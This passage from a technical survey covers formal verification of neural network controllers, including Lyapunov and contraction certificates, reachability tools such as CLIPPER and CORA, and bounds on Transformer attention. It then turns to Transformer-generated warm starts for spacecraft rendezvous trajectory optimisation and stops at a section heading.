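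Li and colleagues note that training on counterexamples often needs a carefully chosen starting network, and that the result can be hard to verify even when it is correct. They prefer certified training, which uses the verifier's bound as the loss. The bound is made of ordinary matrix operations, so training can follow its gradient. The program covers the region with boxes, pushes the bound on each towards the right sign, and splits boxes where training stalls. Isolated counterexamples can also be added to the loss. On a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane, this produced a controller that was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples alone.

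Proving stability around a single resting point does not help a drone that has to follow a moving path. In *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026) instead train a neural controller for contraction, which means that any two runs of the system approach each other exponentially, with distance measured by a metric that may vary with the state. A second network computes the metric, and each network has two hidden layers of 32 units. At run time the drone applies π(x) − π(x′) + u′, where x′ and u′ are the planned state and action, so tracking takes two evaluations of the controller network.

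The proof needs an upper bound on the eigenvalues of every matrix inside a box of matrices. For a quadrotor with ten state variables, the box has 2^100 corners, but a theorem from 1994 shows that checking 2^10 = 1,024 of them is enough. The bounds also depend on how the matrix is written. In a small example, two algebraically equivalent forms of the condition gave bounds of −5.75 to 1.5 and −5 to 0, and only the second proves that the quantity is never positive. Training took 644 seconds on a desktop computer, and the certificate covers the entire intended region, with positions up to 10 units from the origin along each axis and roll and pitch up to 22.5 degrees.

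The tracking guarantee is much narrower than that region suggests. Harapanahalli and colleagues did not prove that the drone stays in the region, and they put no limit on the control inputs. The guarantee holds only if a tube around the planned path fits inside the region. Exact tubes are hard to compute, so they offer a simpler rule that the starting error must be at most 1/√50 (about a seventh) of the path's distance from the region's edge. For a hovering drone, the nearest edge is the limit on roll and pitch, 0.39 radians away, which allows a combined starting error of 0.056. If the rest of its starting state is exact, the drone must start within 0.056 units of its planned position, in a region 20 units wide. The true limit is probably larger. In simulation, the controller did well from random starts throughout the region, and runs that left the region came back, but no theorem covers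 those runs.

### Following the loop for a fixed time

Without a certificate, a verifier can use reachable sets instead. These give a guarantee only up to a time horizon, and the error in computing them builds up over time.

Suppose each step turns the state by 45 degrees around the origin without changing its size, and the starting set is an upright square. The smallest upright box around the turned square is √2 times as wide. Each later step turns the previous box and encloses it in a new one that is again √2 times as wide. After eight steps the real set has made a full turn and is the original square again, but the computed box is 16 times as wide. This is called the wrapping effect, and it appears even when the computation inside each step is exact. Linear bounds written in terms of the starting state avoid it here, because eight turns in a row are still a linear function. With a neural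 network in the loop, the bounds on its units also add slack at every step.

*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) presents CLIPPER, which unrolls the entire run into one graph and applies branch-and-bound to it. CLIPPER can split the starting set, the network's units and the set of states at an intermediate step. With the same number of pieces, splitting at an intermediate step made the final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the starting set. By Akinwande and colleagues' count, CLIPPER solved 10 of the 12 tasks in the test suite. For four of those 10, the property is false and "solved" means that the program computed the reachable sets. CLIPPER proved six of the eight properties that hold.

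The tasks come from ARCH-COMP, a yearly friendly competition for closed-loop verification. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 round, which had four tools: CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach. CORA represents sets by polynomial zonotopes, which can match the rotation and curvature of the true set, unlike boxes. It proved 14 of its 23 instances, refuted seven and left two open. The table compares CORA with CLIPPER on the eight true properties. The hardware and the models of time differ, so only large differences in the times are meaningful.

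| Task | State variables | Hidden layers × units | CLIPPER, discrete time | CORA, continuous time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 × 20 | 0.5 s | 3.2 s |
| Cart with rotating weight | 4 | 3 layers | 0.7 s | 9.0 s |
| Attitude of a rigid body | 6 | 3 × 64 | 3.5 s | 5.2 s |
| Unicycle | 4 | 1 × 500 | 79 s | 8.0 s |
| Navigation, ordinary training | 4 | 2 × 64 | 865 s | 412 s |
| Navigation, robust training | 4 | 2 × 64 | 106 s | 2.3 s |
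| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 × 64 | Not proved | 33 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 × 256 | Not proved | Not proved |

CLIPPER is slow on the unicycle and navigation tasks, where the heading rotates the set of states and CLIPPER's boxes overestimate that set (the wrapping effect). The networks in the two navigation rows have the same size and task, but CORA took about 180 times longer to verify the one with ordinary training, which supports training with verification in mind.

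A tick in such a table can cover very little of the state space. The unicycle starts in a square with sides of 0.05, with its heading known to 0.01 radians. The quadrotor has 12 state variables, but all its angles and rotation rates start at exactly zero. CORA also proved a pole-balancing task, but only after each side of the four-dimensional starting box was shrunk to 40%, which leaves 2.6% of its volume. A Lyapunov proof, by comparison, covers all of S.

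The treatment of time also affects the result. Akinwande and colleagues replace the differential equations with Euler steps, which hold each rate of change constant until the next step. For a single pendulum, CORA proved in continuous time that the angle stays within the required limits, but Akinwande and colleagues found runs of their discrete version that violate them. A proof for the discrete version does not necessarily hold for the pendulum.

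### Repairing a controller that fails the check

If reachability analysis cannot show that a controller is safe, retraining may fix one fault and introduce another. Blocking the last action before the crash often comes too late, as in the head-on aircraft encounters. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) presents ReachECO, a method that searches backwards for the point where a different action would still have helped. It computes reachable sets until one touches the failure set, then looks for another action from the preceding step. If every action leads to failure, it goes back one more step and looks one step further ahead. It records the states from which no action helps, so later searches can avoid them.

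The method requires a controller that divides the state space into cells and uses one action in each. Kresse and colleagues use networks trained by gradient descent and then compiled into Boolean circuits, so a repair can change the action in selected cells without changing the rest of the controller. Two repairs may require different actions in the same cell, so a constraint solver searches for one assignment of actions to cells that satisfies every repair.

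All five controllers trained for a car-following task were repaired, and each was proved safe for unlimited time from about 96% of the states in range where a crash was still avoidable. This took 19 seconds on average and changed about 13% of the cells when the program was given only the definition of a crash. Fine-tuning the controllers on the same information did not make any of them safe in every test run.

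A failed check can be hard to interpret, as with a steering controller in the same paper. It had no unsafe behaviour in 1,000 simulated runs, but the analysis found a possible violation after three steps. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the controller then passed. The test runs almost never visited some of these cells. The original controller may crash in rare cases there, or the computed sets may be too large. Kresse and colleagues cannot tell which, but it makes no difference to getting a proof, and changing cells that the controller hardly uses does little harm.

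### How the work grows with dimension

Cutting each side of a box into ten pieces gives a million boxes for six state variables and a trillion for twelve. This growth is the oldest objection to these methods, and none of the work described above removes it. The number of corners to check for contraction also doubles with each added variable, so each piece of the region requires checking 1,024 corners for ten variables and about a million for twenty.

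In practice the growth is often slower, because a verifier splits only where the bounds are loose. Harapanahalli and colleagues divided their ten-dimensional region into just 100 pieces, splitting only along roll and pitch. The other variables probably needed no splitting because a quadrotor's equations do not depend on its position. But this saving depends on the system. The docking task has only four state variables, yet CORA's computed set blew up while the simulated runs looked stable. The task's starting box is large, with each position coordinate between 70 and 106 metres, and its network is among the largest in the suite. For now, such proofs handle up to about ten or twelve state variables. Kresse and colleagues, who tested their method on small systems, call scaling it to higher dimensions their most important open problem.

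### Estimated states

These proofs also assume perfect sensors. If the parking robot's reading is off by e, its next position is 0.5x − 0.5e. With errors of up to 0.1 metres, it may stop anywhere within 0.1 metres of the charging point, and the theorem that it converges to the point no longer applies.

The verifier can treat e as one more input. Li and colleagues give a version of the Lyapunov conditions for disturbances that add at most ν to V at each step, under which the system never leaves S if ν/κ ≤ ρ. For the robot, κ = 0.5 and ν = 0.05, so ρ can be as small as 0.1, which matches the direct calculation. An error of 1.5 metres, like that of the faulty sensor in the wall example, would require ρ = 1.5, but the checked box reaches only to 1, so there would be no guarantee.

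This works well for a sensor with a hard limit on its error, but it adds one dimension for each uncertain reading. An estimator that combines readings over time has its own state, which should also be included in the closed loop. For a learned estimator that works from camera images, designers usually don't know a hard limit and can get at most a bound that holds with some probability, measured on data.

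### Bugs and rounding

Users have to take most verifiers' proofs on trust, as with Marabou's result for the antibiotic controller. The people who build verifiers take this seriously, and they meet every year at VNN-COMP, a competition that tests verifiers on queries about networks in isolation. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the latest round, held in Lisbon. In the 2025 round, which α,β-CROWN won, a correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). A tool could therefore expect to gain from guessing only if its guesses were right more than 15 times out of 16.

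For most queries, though, nobody knows the right answer. If two tools disagree, the organisers accept the one that reports a violation only if it can produce a valid counterexample. A false proof is not penalised when no other tool finds the bad input. Two sets of queries with known answers address this. In SoundnessBench every property is false, and the designers hid the counterexamples where gradient search tends to miss them, so any reported proof points to a bug. SAT ReLU encodes 100 logic puzzles, half of them solvable, as networks. Such tests catch some bugs, but passing them does not show that a verifier has none. A stronger remedy would be for the verifier to save its final list of boxes and bounds so that a second, much simpler program could recompute them.

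To keep the problem simple, the competition's Lyapunov queries replace the equations of a planar quadrotor with a small ReLU network that approximates them. Even without bugs, a proof holds for the network and would extend to the quadrotor only if someone also bounded the approximation error.

Rounding errors, which already kept Reluplex from guaranteeing soundness, also affect the controller, because the theorems are about real numbers and the controller computes in floating point. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, because representable numbers near 100,000,000 are 8 apart. Subtracting 100,000,000 from itself and then adding 1 gives 1. A verifier can therefore compute a slightly wrong bound, and a controller can output a slightly different action on a chip that adds in another order. Some tools guard against their own rounding errors.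 Kaulen and colleagues report that PyRAT, which ranked third in 2025, keeps its bounds valid under floating-point rounding, but this alone does not cover the deployed controller's arithmetic.

In practice, designers can handle rounding error by leaving a margin. If F stays below −0.01 over a box and rounding can change it by at most a millionth, the proof still holds. A Lyapunov function has no such margin close to the resting state, because F goes to zero there along with V. The designer can exclude a small neighbourhood of that state from the claim, as Li and colleagues do in continuous time, or treat rounding as another bounded disturbance. Kresse and colleagues' Boolean circuits avoid rounding error in the controller, since the circuit analysed is bit for bit the one that runs on the machine.

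## What can be proved about a Transformer's output

A ReLU network becomes linear once a verifier fixes whether each unit is active or inactive, but attention stays nonlinear however finely the verifier splits the problem. An attention layer multiplies each input vector, usually called a token, by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. Token A's score for token B is the dot product of A's query and B's key. Softmax turns A's scores into weights, and A's output is the weighted sum of all the values.

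If the sensor readings are uncertain, attention multiplies uncertain numbers together, both when it computes the scores and when it applies the attention weights to the values. A ReLU layer multiplies uncertain numbers only by fixed, learned weights. Softmax also divides by a total that depends on all the scores, so every score affects every attention weight. A controller's tokens are often its own past states, so if it reads the last 20 steps, one bad position estimate influences 20 actions.

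### Two tokens

Suppose a token attends to two tokens with scores s₁ and s₂, each somewhere between 0 and 1, and values +1 and −1. The output is w₁ − w₂, where

w₁ = exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂))

and w₂ = 1 − w₁. Dividing top and bottom by exp(s₁) gives w₁ = 1/(1 + exp(s₂ − s₁)), so only the difference between the scores matters. It runs from −1 to 1, so w₁ runs from 0.269 to 0.731 and the output from −0.46 to 0.46.

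Interval arithmetic on the original formula gives a much looser bound. The numerator lies between 1 and 2.72 and the denominator between 2 and 5.44, so the bound is 0.18 to 1.36 for each weight and −1.18 to 1.18 for the output. This is wider than the range from −1 to 1, which is known without any calculation because it contains every average of +1 and −1.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, presented the first verifier for Transformers, which replaces each step with linear bounds. An exponential lies below the line joining its end points and above any of its tangents, and so does the reciprocal 1/D of the denominator D. For a product xy with x ≥ a and y ≥ b, the quantity (x − a)(y − b) cannot be negative, so

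xy ≥ bx + ay − ab,

which is a plane. With well-chosen tangents, these rules give w₁ ≥ 0.393 + 0.060s₁ − 0.124s₂. The smallest value of the right-hand side is 0.269, at s₁ = 0 and s₂ = 1, which is exactly right. The same rules give an upper bound on w₁ no better than about 0.97. But w₂ is also at least 0.269, and the weights sum to 1, so w₁ is at most 0.731. The gap has closed.

Real attention layers have more tokens, which brings the slack back. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (2023) reduced it with tighter curved bounds on the weights, and reports that linear versions of these bounds raised the share of test images verified. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) skips the bounds on individual weights and computes the exact range of the weighted sum. Raising one token's score always moves the output towards that token's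 value, so the output is lowest when every score is at one end of its interval. Tokens with low values get their highest scores, and the others get their lowest. Once the K tokens are sorted by value, a program needs to try only K + 1 ways of splitting them into these two groups, instead of all 2^K combinations. For the two tokens above, the three candidates are 0, −0.46 and 0.

A sound method can tighten this bound only by using information beyond the values and the separate score intervals, such as the fact that two scores depend on the same sensor reading.

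### Products that share an input

Suppose a query is x and a key is 1 − x, where x is a sensor reading between 0 and 1. Their product is at most 0.25. Interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 1 because it allows both factors to be 1 at the same time. The upper plane that Shi and colleagues use equals the query here, so its maximum is also 1. Another valid upper plane equals the key and has the same maximum.

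Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) mix the two planes in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*. Any mixture (1 − α) × query + α × key, with α between 0 and 1, is a sound upper bound. At α = 0.5 the mixture equals 0.5 for every x, half of what either plane gives alone. The smaller of two planes P and Q is P − ReLU(P − Q), so choosing α is the same problem as choosing the slope of the lower bound on a ReLU unit. The same gradient search solves both.

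Polynomial zonotopes, which CORA uses for closed loops, can give even tighter bounds. If x = 0.5 + 0.5a, with a between −1 and 1, the product x(1 − x) becomes 0.25 − 0.25a². Since a² is never negative, the maximum is exactly 0.25. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) keeps scores in this form and adds the constraint that attention weights sum to 1. However, the expressions grow, because multiplying two of them multiplies their numbers of terms.

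Layer normalisation causes a separate difficulty because a small change in its input can cause a large change in its output. It subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. A vector with two entries becomes close to (1, −1) if the first entry is clearly larger and close to (−1, 1) if it is clearly smaller, so moving from (0.1, 0) to (−0.1, 0) changes the first output by almost 2. Shi and colleagues left the division out of the models they trained, with little effect on accuracy, and Liu and colleagues did the same in their standard models. The resulting proofs apply only to Transformers without the division. Zhang and colleagues kept the division and used the fact that, before the learned rescaling, no normalised entry of a vector of length d can exceed √(d − 1) in size. This stops the bounds from growing without limit from layer to layer, although for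 d = 128 it still allows values up to 11.3.

### Results so far

Most of this work concerns classifiers. The usual question is whether the predicted label stays the same when the input changes slightly, which corresponds to checking a single call of a controller.

Shi and colleagues computed how far the vector for one word of a Yelp review can move with the predicted sentiment provably unchanged. The average distance was 0.48 for a one-layer Transformer, 0.15 for two layers and 0.07 for three. The nearest real word that flipped the prediction was about 1.0 to 1.1 away at every depth, so the proved share of that distance fell from 48% with one layer to 7% with three. With interval arithmetic, the provable distance was only 0.0003 for one layer and less than a billionth for three. These are averages over ten sentences.

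Mixing the planes recovers part of what was lost. Liu and colleagues ran 1,400 verification tasks on models with up to six layers, including TinyBERT, a small four-layer language model. Their method proved about the same distances as the 2020 method on one-layer models, and distances up to 3.6 times as large on six-layer models.

Other studies fix the size of the perturbation and report the share of cases verified:

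| Work | Model and task | Perturbation | Share verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi | Small attention model, handwritten 0 or 1, 49 image patches | Every pixel, up to 0.03 | 92.5% (46.5% with standard bounds) |
| Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi | The same task with 16 patches | Every pixel, up to 0.05 | 26.0% (0.2%) |
| Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi | One full Transformer block, ten types of clothing | Every pixel, up to 0.02 | 14.0% (5.6%) |
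| Zhang and colleagues | BERT-tiny, sentiment | Every entry of every word vector, up to 0.002 | 95% |
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, next word | Every entry of every word vector, up to 0.002 | 40% |

The digit rates count only images that the model classified correctly, while the clothing rate counts all images, 70.8% of which the model classified correctly. These image models work like small vision Transformers, which treat patches of an image as tokens. The exact softmax calculation is also fast. On one small attention block, it verified 62.5% of cases in well under a second each, while branch-and-bound with a ten-minute limit verified 50%.

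The BERT-tiny and GPT-2 rates fall short of proof, though they appear to be a large advance in scale. Zhang and colleagues replace the whole stack of layers with one linear approximation around the input, plus a remainder for the error, to keep the number of terms down. They have a formula that safely bounds this remainder, but for the reported rates they estimate it from samples and multiply by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2. They call the results sound, and their attacks found no counterexample in 450 cases, but a sampled estimate can miss a rare bad input, just as test runs can.

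The perturbations are also tiny. Zhang and colleagues put them at 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest other word. The GPT-2 figure rises from 40% to 90% if the comparison includes only the 20 most likely words, because this leaves out the other 50,000 or so, which have only a crude bound. In a larger GPT-2 model, they tested whether the most-attended token in the second layer stays the same under a perturbation of 0.0005. They certified this in 41% of cases, although attacks failed to change the token in 91%. Each sample took about 45 minutes.

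General-purpose verifiers have also started to support Transformers. Kaulen and colleagues list α,β-CROWN and PyRAT as supporting them in VNN-COMP 2025. Another entrant, NNV, included a conformal prediction mode that scales better to large networks but gives only probabilistic guarantees.

### Limits on sensitivity and on algorithms

Limiting how sensitive the network is to its input might make these bounds unnecessary. A function has a Lipschitz constant L if moving the input by a distance d never moves the output by more than L × d. If L were known, checking a controller on a fine enough grid of states would also cover the states in between.

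Dot-product attention has no Lipschitz constant that holds for all inputs. Take three scalar tokens, x, a and −a, with a positive, and let the queries, keys and values equal the tokens. At x = 0, the token x gives each token a weight of one third. A small increase in x raises the score of a and lowers the score of −a in proportion to a, which moves weight between two values that are 2a apart. The output at x therefore changes (1 + 2a²)/3 times as fast as x, which is 67 times as fast for a = 10 and 6,667 times as fast for a = 100. No single constant works for every a. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih published the general result in 2021.

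A Lipschitz constant exists if the inputs are bounded, and layer normalisation before attention bounds them. The constant can still be so large that the grid would need an impractical number of points.

No algorithm can decide, for every softmax Transformer with unlimited steps and memory, whether it ever outputs a forbidden action. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)* (2026) cites proofs that such Transformers are Turing-complete, which means they can carry out any computation. An algorithm that could check all of them for forbidden actions could therefore also decide whether any given program ever halts, which is impossible. A real controller can still be verified in principle, because it reads a fixed number of past steps and stores each number in a fixed number of bits. It has finitely many possible inputs, and a program could try them all, but two 32-bit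 sensor readings alone have about 18 billion billion combinations.

### Closing the loop

No one seems to have published a closed-loop safety proof for a trained Transformer controller like those for small ReLU networks. The closest work is *Generalizable Optimal Control with Transformers* (Bin Mohaya, AL-Sunni and colleagues, 2026), which trained one Transformer to imitate the optimal controllers of many linear systems, such as motors and robot arms. The Transformer's inputs are a window of recent states and the weights of the cost function, but not the system's equations.

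Bin Mohaya and colleagues prove that the state stays in a region around the resting point for all time if the network's action is always close enough to the optimal one. For the parking robot, suppose the optimal action halves the distance to the charging point and the network's action is off by at most c. The robot stays within a distance r of the point if 0.5r + c ≤ r, so c can be at most 0.5r. But the theorem sets c to the largest possible network action plus the largest optimal action. Each is about 0.5r for a network that imitates well, so c is about r and the condition fails. This bound on c does not depend on how accurate the network is. A verifier that bounded the actual difference between the two actions might make the theorem usable, but Bin Mohaya and colleagues did not calculate the constants for their systems.

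Their numerical results are statistical. For each of 28 systems, they set a limit on excess cost from 200 runs, then counted how often 1,000 fresh runs of 500 steps exceeded it. With 95% confidence for each system, the probability of exceeding the limit is below 3.1%. The limit is within 10% of the optimal cost for 20 systems, but for the other eight the certificate permits quite poor control. For the inverted pendulum, the limit is about 12 times the optimum. The certificate also covers only cost over 500 steps from randomly drawn starts, and a low-cost run can still enter a failure set.

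A proof for all time would need a certificate over the whole window, because the current state no longer determines the next action. Suppose the parking robot's next position is x − 0.5p, where p is its previous position. Starting from x = 1 with p = 0, it moves through 1, 0.5, 0, −0.25, −0.25, −0.125 and so on, and settles at the charging point. But it passes through 0 on the way and leaves again, so no Lyapunov function of x alone can fall at every step. The function

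V = x² − xp + 0.5p²

does work, and halves at every step.

A Transformer controller reads a window of recent states, and each step drops the oldest state and appends the newest. Li and colleagues note that Transformers fit the computation graphs their verifier accepts, so a designer could already write down the Lyapunov condition for a fixed-length window in which every state is bounded. The main obstacle is the number of uncertain inputs. A quadrotor with 12 state variables and a 20-step window has 240, while closed-loop proofs for ordinary networks handle up to about ten or twelve. Most combinations of those 240 values can never occur, because consecutive states have to obey the physics, and excluding them would leave a proof much less to check.

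A proof covering a fixed length of time could start from far fewer uncertain numbers. Bin Mohaya and colleagues fill the missing history with zeros at the start of a run, so only the quadrotor's 12 initial values would be uncertain. But the bounds would have to pass through every attention layer at every step, and they already loosen badly over three layers. A designer who needs a guarantee sooner can get it from another component, such as an optimiser that corrects the Transformer's plan.

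## Spacecraft rendezvous: a Transformer proposes the trajectory and an optimiser enforces the constraints

A spacecraft docking with a space station has to plan a series of short burns that bring it to the docking port using little fuel and without entering a forbidden zone around the station. An optimiser can solve this problem, but its speed and the quality of its plan depend on the trajectory it starts from. *Transformers for Trajectory Optimization with Application to Spacecraft Rendezvous* (Guffanti, D'Amico and Gammelli, 2023) presented the Autonomous Rendezvous Transformer, which generates this starting trajectory, known as a warm start. The optimiser then corrects the trajectory until it meets the constraints. The safety guarantee comes from the optimiser and its model of the motion. Guffanti and colleagues state that the network's own trajectories carry no hard guarantee.

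### Generating a trajectory

The Transformer treats a trajectory as a sequence with four tokens for each time step:

- the reward-to-go, which is minus the fuel that the rest of the trajectory will use, measured as a total change in velocity
- the constraint-to-go, which is the number of remaining steps inside the forbidden zone
- the state, six numbers for the spacecraft's motion relative to the station
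- the control, which is the change in velocity from a burn along each of three axes

The data set contained 400,000 optimised trajectories around the International Space Station, and 90% of them were used for training. Some came from a simplified problem without the forbidden zone, so the training data also included trajectories that cross it, labelled with the number of violations.

To generate a new trajectory, the user supplies the starting state, a fuel target and a constraint-to-go of zero. The network outputs the first burn, and the program updates the other tokens. If the target is 0.25 metres per second and the first burn uses 0.05, the reward-to-go rises from −0.25 to −0.20. The constraint-to-go of zero specifies a trajectory with no violations, but nothing in the network prevents a burn that leads into the forbidden zone.

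The network can also predict the next state, or the program can compute it from the equations of orbital motion. The equations work better. On test trajectories with a forbidden zone, the root-mean-square error in the final position was 35 metres with predicted states and 17 metres with computed ones, both large enough to miss the docking port.

### Correcting it with sequential convex programming

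A spacecraft can pass a station on either side, but the average of two such paths may run through the station. The set of allowed paths is therefore nonconvex. The fastest solvers work only on convex sets, so sequential convex programming solves a series of convex approximations, each built around the previous solution.

Suppose the forbidden zone is a circle of radius 50 metres around the station, and at some time step the current trajectory is at (60, 80), which is 100 metres away. The direction from the station to this point is (0.6, 0.8). The program requires the new position (x, y) to satisfy

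0.6x + 0.8y ≥ 50

The edge of this region is a line that touches the circle, so every point that satisfies the inequality is outside the circle. The constraint also rules out some safe points, such as (60, −80). The program draws one line for each time step, finds the trajectory beyond all the lines that uses the least fuel, and draws new lines around the result. A trust region limits how far the trajectory can move in each round. In Guffanti and colleagues' set-up, this limit shrinks from 200 metres to 1 metre over at most 20 rounds.

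The starting trajectory therefore matters. If it passes below the station, the lines are below the station too, and the solver is unlikely to find a route above that uses less fuel. The usual starting trajectory is the solution to the problem without the forbidden zone. A convex solver finds it in a fraction of a second, but it may cut through the zone.

The constraints apply only at the 100 time steps, which are almost a minute apart for a transfer lasting one orbit. They do not cover the motion between steps.

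### A margin for Gaussian errors

So far the spacecraft is exactly where the plan puts it. Suppose instead that its true position is p + e, where p is the planned position and e is a Gaussian error with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ. If a is the direction (0.6, 0.8), the constraint on the true position is a · (p + e) ≥ 50. The error affects this constraint only through its component along a, a · e, which is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, where σ² = aᵀΣa.

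The constraint fails when a · e is less than 50 − a · p, which has probability Φ((50 − a · p)/σ), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. This is at most δ exactly when

a · p ≥ 50 + zσ

where z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability δ. The chance constraint has become an ordinary linear constraint with a margin of zσ. For δ = 1%, z is 2.33, and for δ = 0.1% it is 3.09. With σ = 2 metres, the margins are 4.7 and 6.2 metres, so a tenfold reduction in risk takes only another 1.5 metres.

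*Towards Robust Spacecraft Trajectory Optimization via Transformers* (Takubo, Gammelli and colleagues, 2024) used the 3.09σ margin to cover errors in navigation, thrust and the motion model. It also required passive safety, meaning that a spacecraft that loses control at any time step must drift for a full orbit without entering the forbidden zone. The 0.1% allowance applies to each of the 100 steps separately, so adding the allowances together only limits the risk for the whole transfer to 10%. The real risk is probably much lower, because the spacecraft is far from the zone for most of the trip.

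The formula depends heavily on the Gaussian assumption. Under a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails, an error exceeds 3.09σ in a given direction with probability 0.63%, about six times the risk threshold. If the designer knows only the mean and standard deviation, the probability could be as high as 9.5%.

### A margin from measured errors

Natraj, Sinopoli and Kantaros (2026), in *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics*, replace the formula with measurements. They assume that the designer has an approximate model for planning and can run the real robot to collect calibration data. The procedure has four steps:

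1. Draw planning problems at random, each with its own start, goal and obstacles.
2. Solve each problem with the approximate model, run the plans on the real robot, and record the largest distance between the planned and actual states at any time step.
3. Apply the split conformal rule to these distances to get a bound q.
4. For a new problem, enlarge every obstacle by q, shrink the goal region by q, and plan with the approximate model as before.

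With probability at least 1 − α, the real robot stays within q of the plan throughout the run, so it avoids the obstacles and reaches the goal. This guarantee requires no assumption about the shape of the error distribution. It covers the whole run with one probability, so there is no need to add up the failure probabilities allowed at each time step.

Wider margins change the robot's path and therefore its errors, so Natraj and colleagues define a problem's score as the worst deviation over every plan that solves it under the approximate model. A plan that respects the wider margins is one of these plans, so the bound still covers it. In practice, though, they can run only a finite set of plans, and a plan outside that set could deviate further.

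The probability is also an average over planning problems. Suppose α is 5% and the enlarged obstacles leave only half of the problems solvable. If all the failures fall in that half, 10% of the plans that the robot runs would fail.

The main difficulty for spacecraft is data, because no one will fly the 999 or more dockings needed to calibrate a planner for a failure probability of 0.1%. A detailed simulator could supply the runs, but the guarantee would then hold only for the simulator. The method also uses the same q in every direction and at every step, whereas the Gaussian margin can shrink where navigation is accurate. If q is larger than the goal region, no plan exists.

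### What a learned start gains

In the original study, the learned start helped most where the conventional start passed through the forbidden zone. In those cases it reduced the fuel used above the simplified problem's lower bound by more than 20% on average. Total computing time was about two seconds with either start, because the network's slower inference cancelled out the time saved in the optimiser. The optimiser's failure rate was up to half a percentage point higher with the learned start.

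Takubo and colleagues (2024) used 115,000 trajectories for each version of the problem and held out a tenth for testing. Their abstract reports up to 30% lower cost and 50% fewer infeasible cases, while the detailed results give cost reductions of up to 35% without uncertainty and 22% with the chance constraint. These are again reductions in excess fuel, and the largest were in the hardest cases. In one of the most favourable examples, total fuel use fell by 9%, from 5.29 to 4.79 metres per second. Most differences were below 0.25 metres per second, and in some cases the learned start made the final plan more than 1 metre per second worse.

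Learned warm starts have also been tested in space, though not with a Transformer. *Deep Learning Warm Starts for Trajectory Optimization on the International Space Station* (Banerjee, Cauligi and Pavone, 2025) reports a test on 13 February 2025 on Astrobee, a cube-shaped robot 30 centimetres wide that flies inside the station. A feedforward network with three hidden layers takes the start, the goal and the obstacle, and outputs the coefficients of cubic curves for the motion and the thrust. Astrobee flew 18 trajectories with virtual obstacles, and the planner solved each problem from both a conventional and a learned start.

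| Type of flight | Iterations, conventional start | Iterations, learned start |
|---|---|---|
| Movement without rotation | 2,096 (8.3 s) | 2,357 (8.9 s) |
| With rotation | 634 (2.6 s) | 254 (1.1 s) |
| Obstacles like those in training | 4,182 (14.3 s) | 2,106 (7.0 s) |
| Unfamiliar obstacles | 2,855 (11.2 s) | 3,065 (12.7 s) |

Movement without rotation is a convex problem, so the optimiser's starting trajectory hardly matters. With unfamiliar obstacles, the network often produced a path straight through them, which the optimiser had to repair. These results are averages over few flights, but the distribution shift had the hoped-for effect of adding time and leaving obstacle avoidance to the optimiser.

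The hardest problem so far is the final approach to a tumbling object with a robotic arm, where every movement of the arm also turns the spacecraft. Takubo, Adang and colleagues (2026), in *Transformer-Based Warm-Starting for Feasible and Optimal Terminal Approach to Tumbling Objects*, split the problem into two stages and used a Transformer to warm-start only the second, which plans the rotation and the arm and takes about 90% of the computing time. They trained on 90,000 optimised trajectories and tested on 300 held-out scenarios, using a small computer of the kind a spacecraft could carry. The best version reduced the optimiser's average number of iterations by 32%, from 20.5 to 13.8, with the same final objective value. Second-stage computing time fell by only 16%, from 4.20 to 3.54 seconds, because the network itself took 0.76 seconds. Another version, which predicted five actions at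 a time, was slower than starting the optimiser conventionally.

### How often the raw trajectories are unsafe

Takubo, Dwivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Conditioned Safe Trajectory Generation for Spacecraft Rendezvous*, measured safety before and after the optimiser's corrections. Their planner takes a typed command, such as an order to approach a target and then circle it. A small language model converts the command into vectors, which the Transformer processes before the trajectory tokens. The optimiser then searches for a safe trajectory close to the Transformer's draft, so that the corrections preserve the manoeuvre the operator requested.

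The method was tested on two simulated tasks. In one, a robot floating on an air cushion over a flat table has to avoid three obstacles. In the other, a spacecraft in orbit has to stay outside a 25-metre sphere around its target at all times, including between time steps, and for a further orbit if any burn stops partway. The test used 1,000 new scenarios. The results table covers commands worded differently from those in training, and each range in it spans six types of manoeuvre.

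| Task | Start | Safe before correction | Optimiser converged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table | Transformer | 59–85% | 99–100% |
| Table | Conventional | 37–49% | 94–100% |
| Orbit | Transformer | 7.5–22.5% | 94–100% |
| Orbit | Conventional | 0–2.3% | 85–95% |

In the tests on the table, between 15% and 41% of the trajectories the Transformer proposed broke the safety constraints. In orbit, more than three quarters did for every type of manoeuvre. They were still better starting points for the optimiser than the conventional ones, which were almost never safe in orbit. In the 2024 study, most raw trajectories were passively safe, but they generally missed the target state, so they were not usable plans either.

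A corrected trajectory may be safe but not what the operator wanted. For one type of flyby, only 36% of the corrected trajectories came within twice the training tolerance of the required points. The Transformer also chooses where the manoeuvre ends, and the optimiser does not change that end point. A separate monitor rejects commands that are too different from those in training. It rejected all 200 test commands for two manoeuvres that were not in the training data, one of which was a collision with the target.

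### When the optimiser fails

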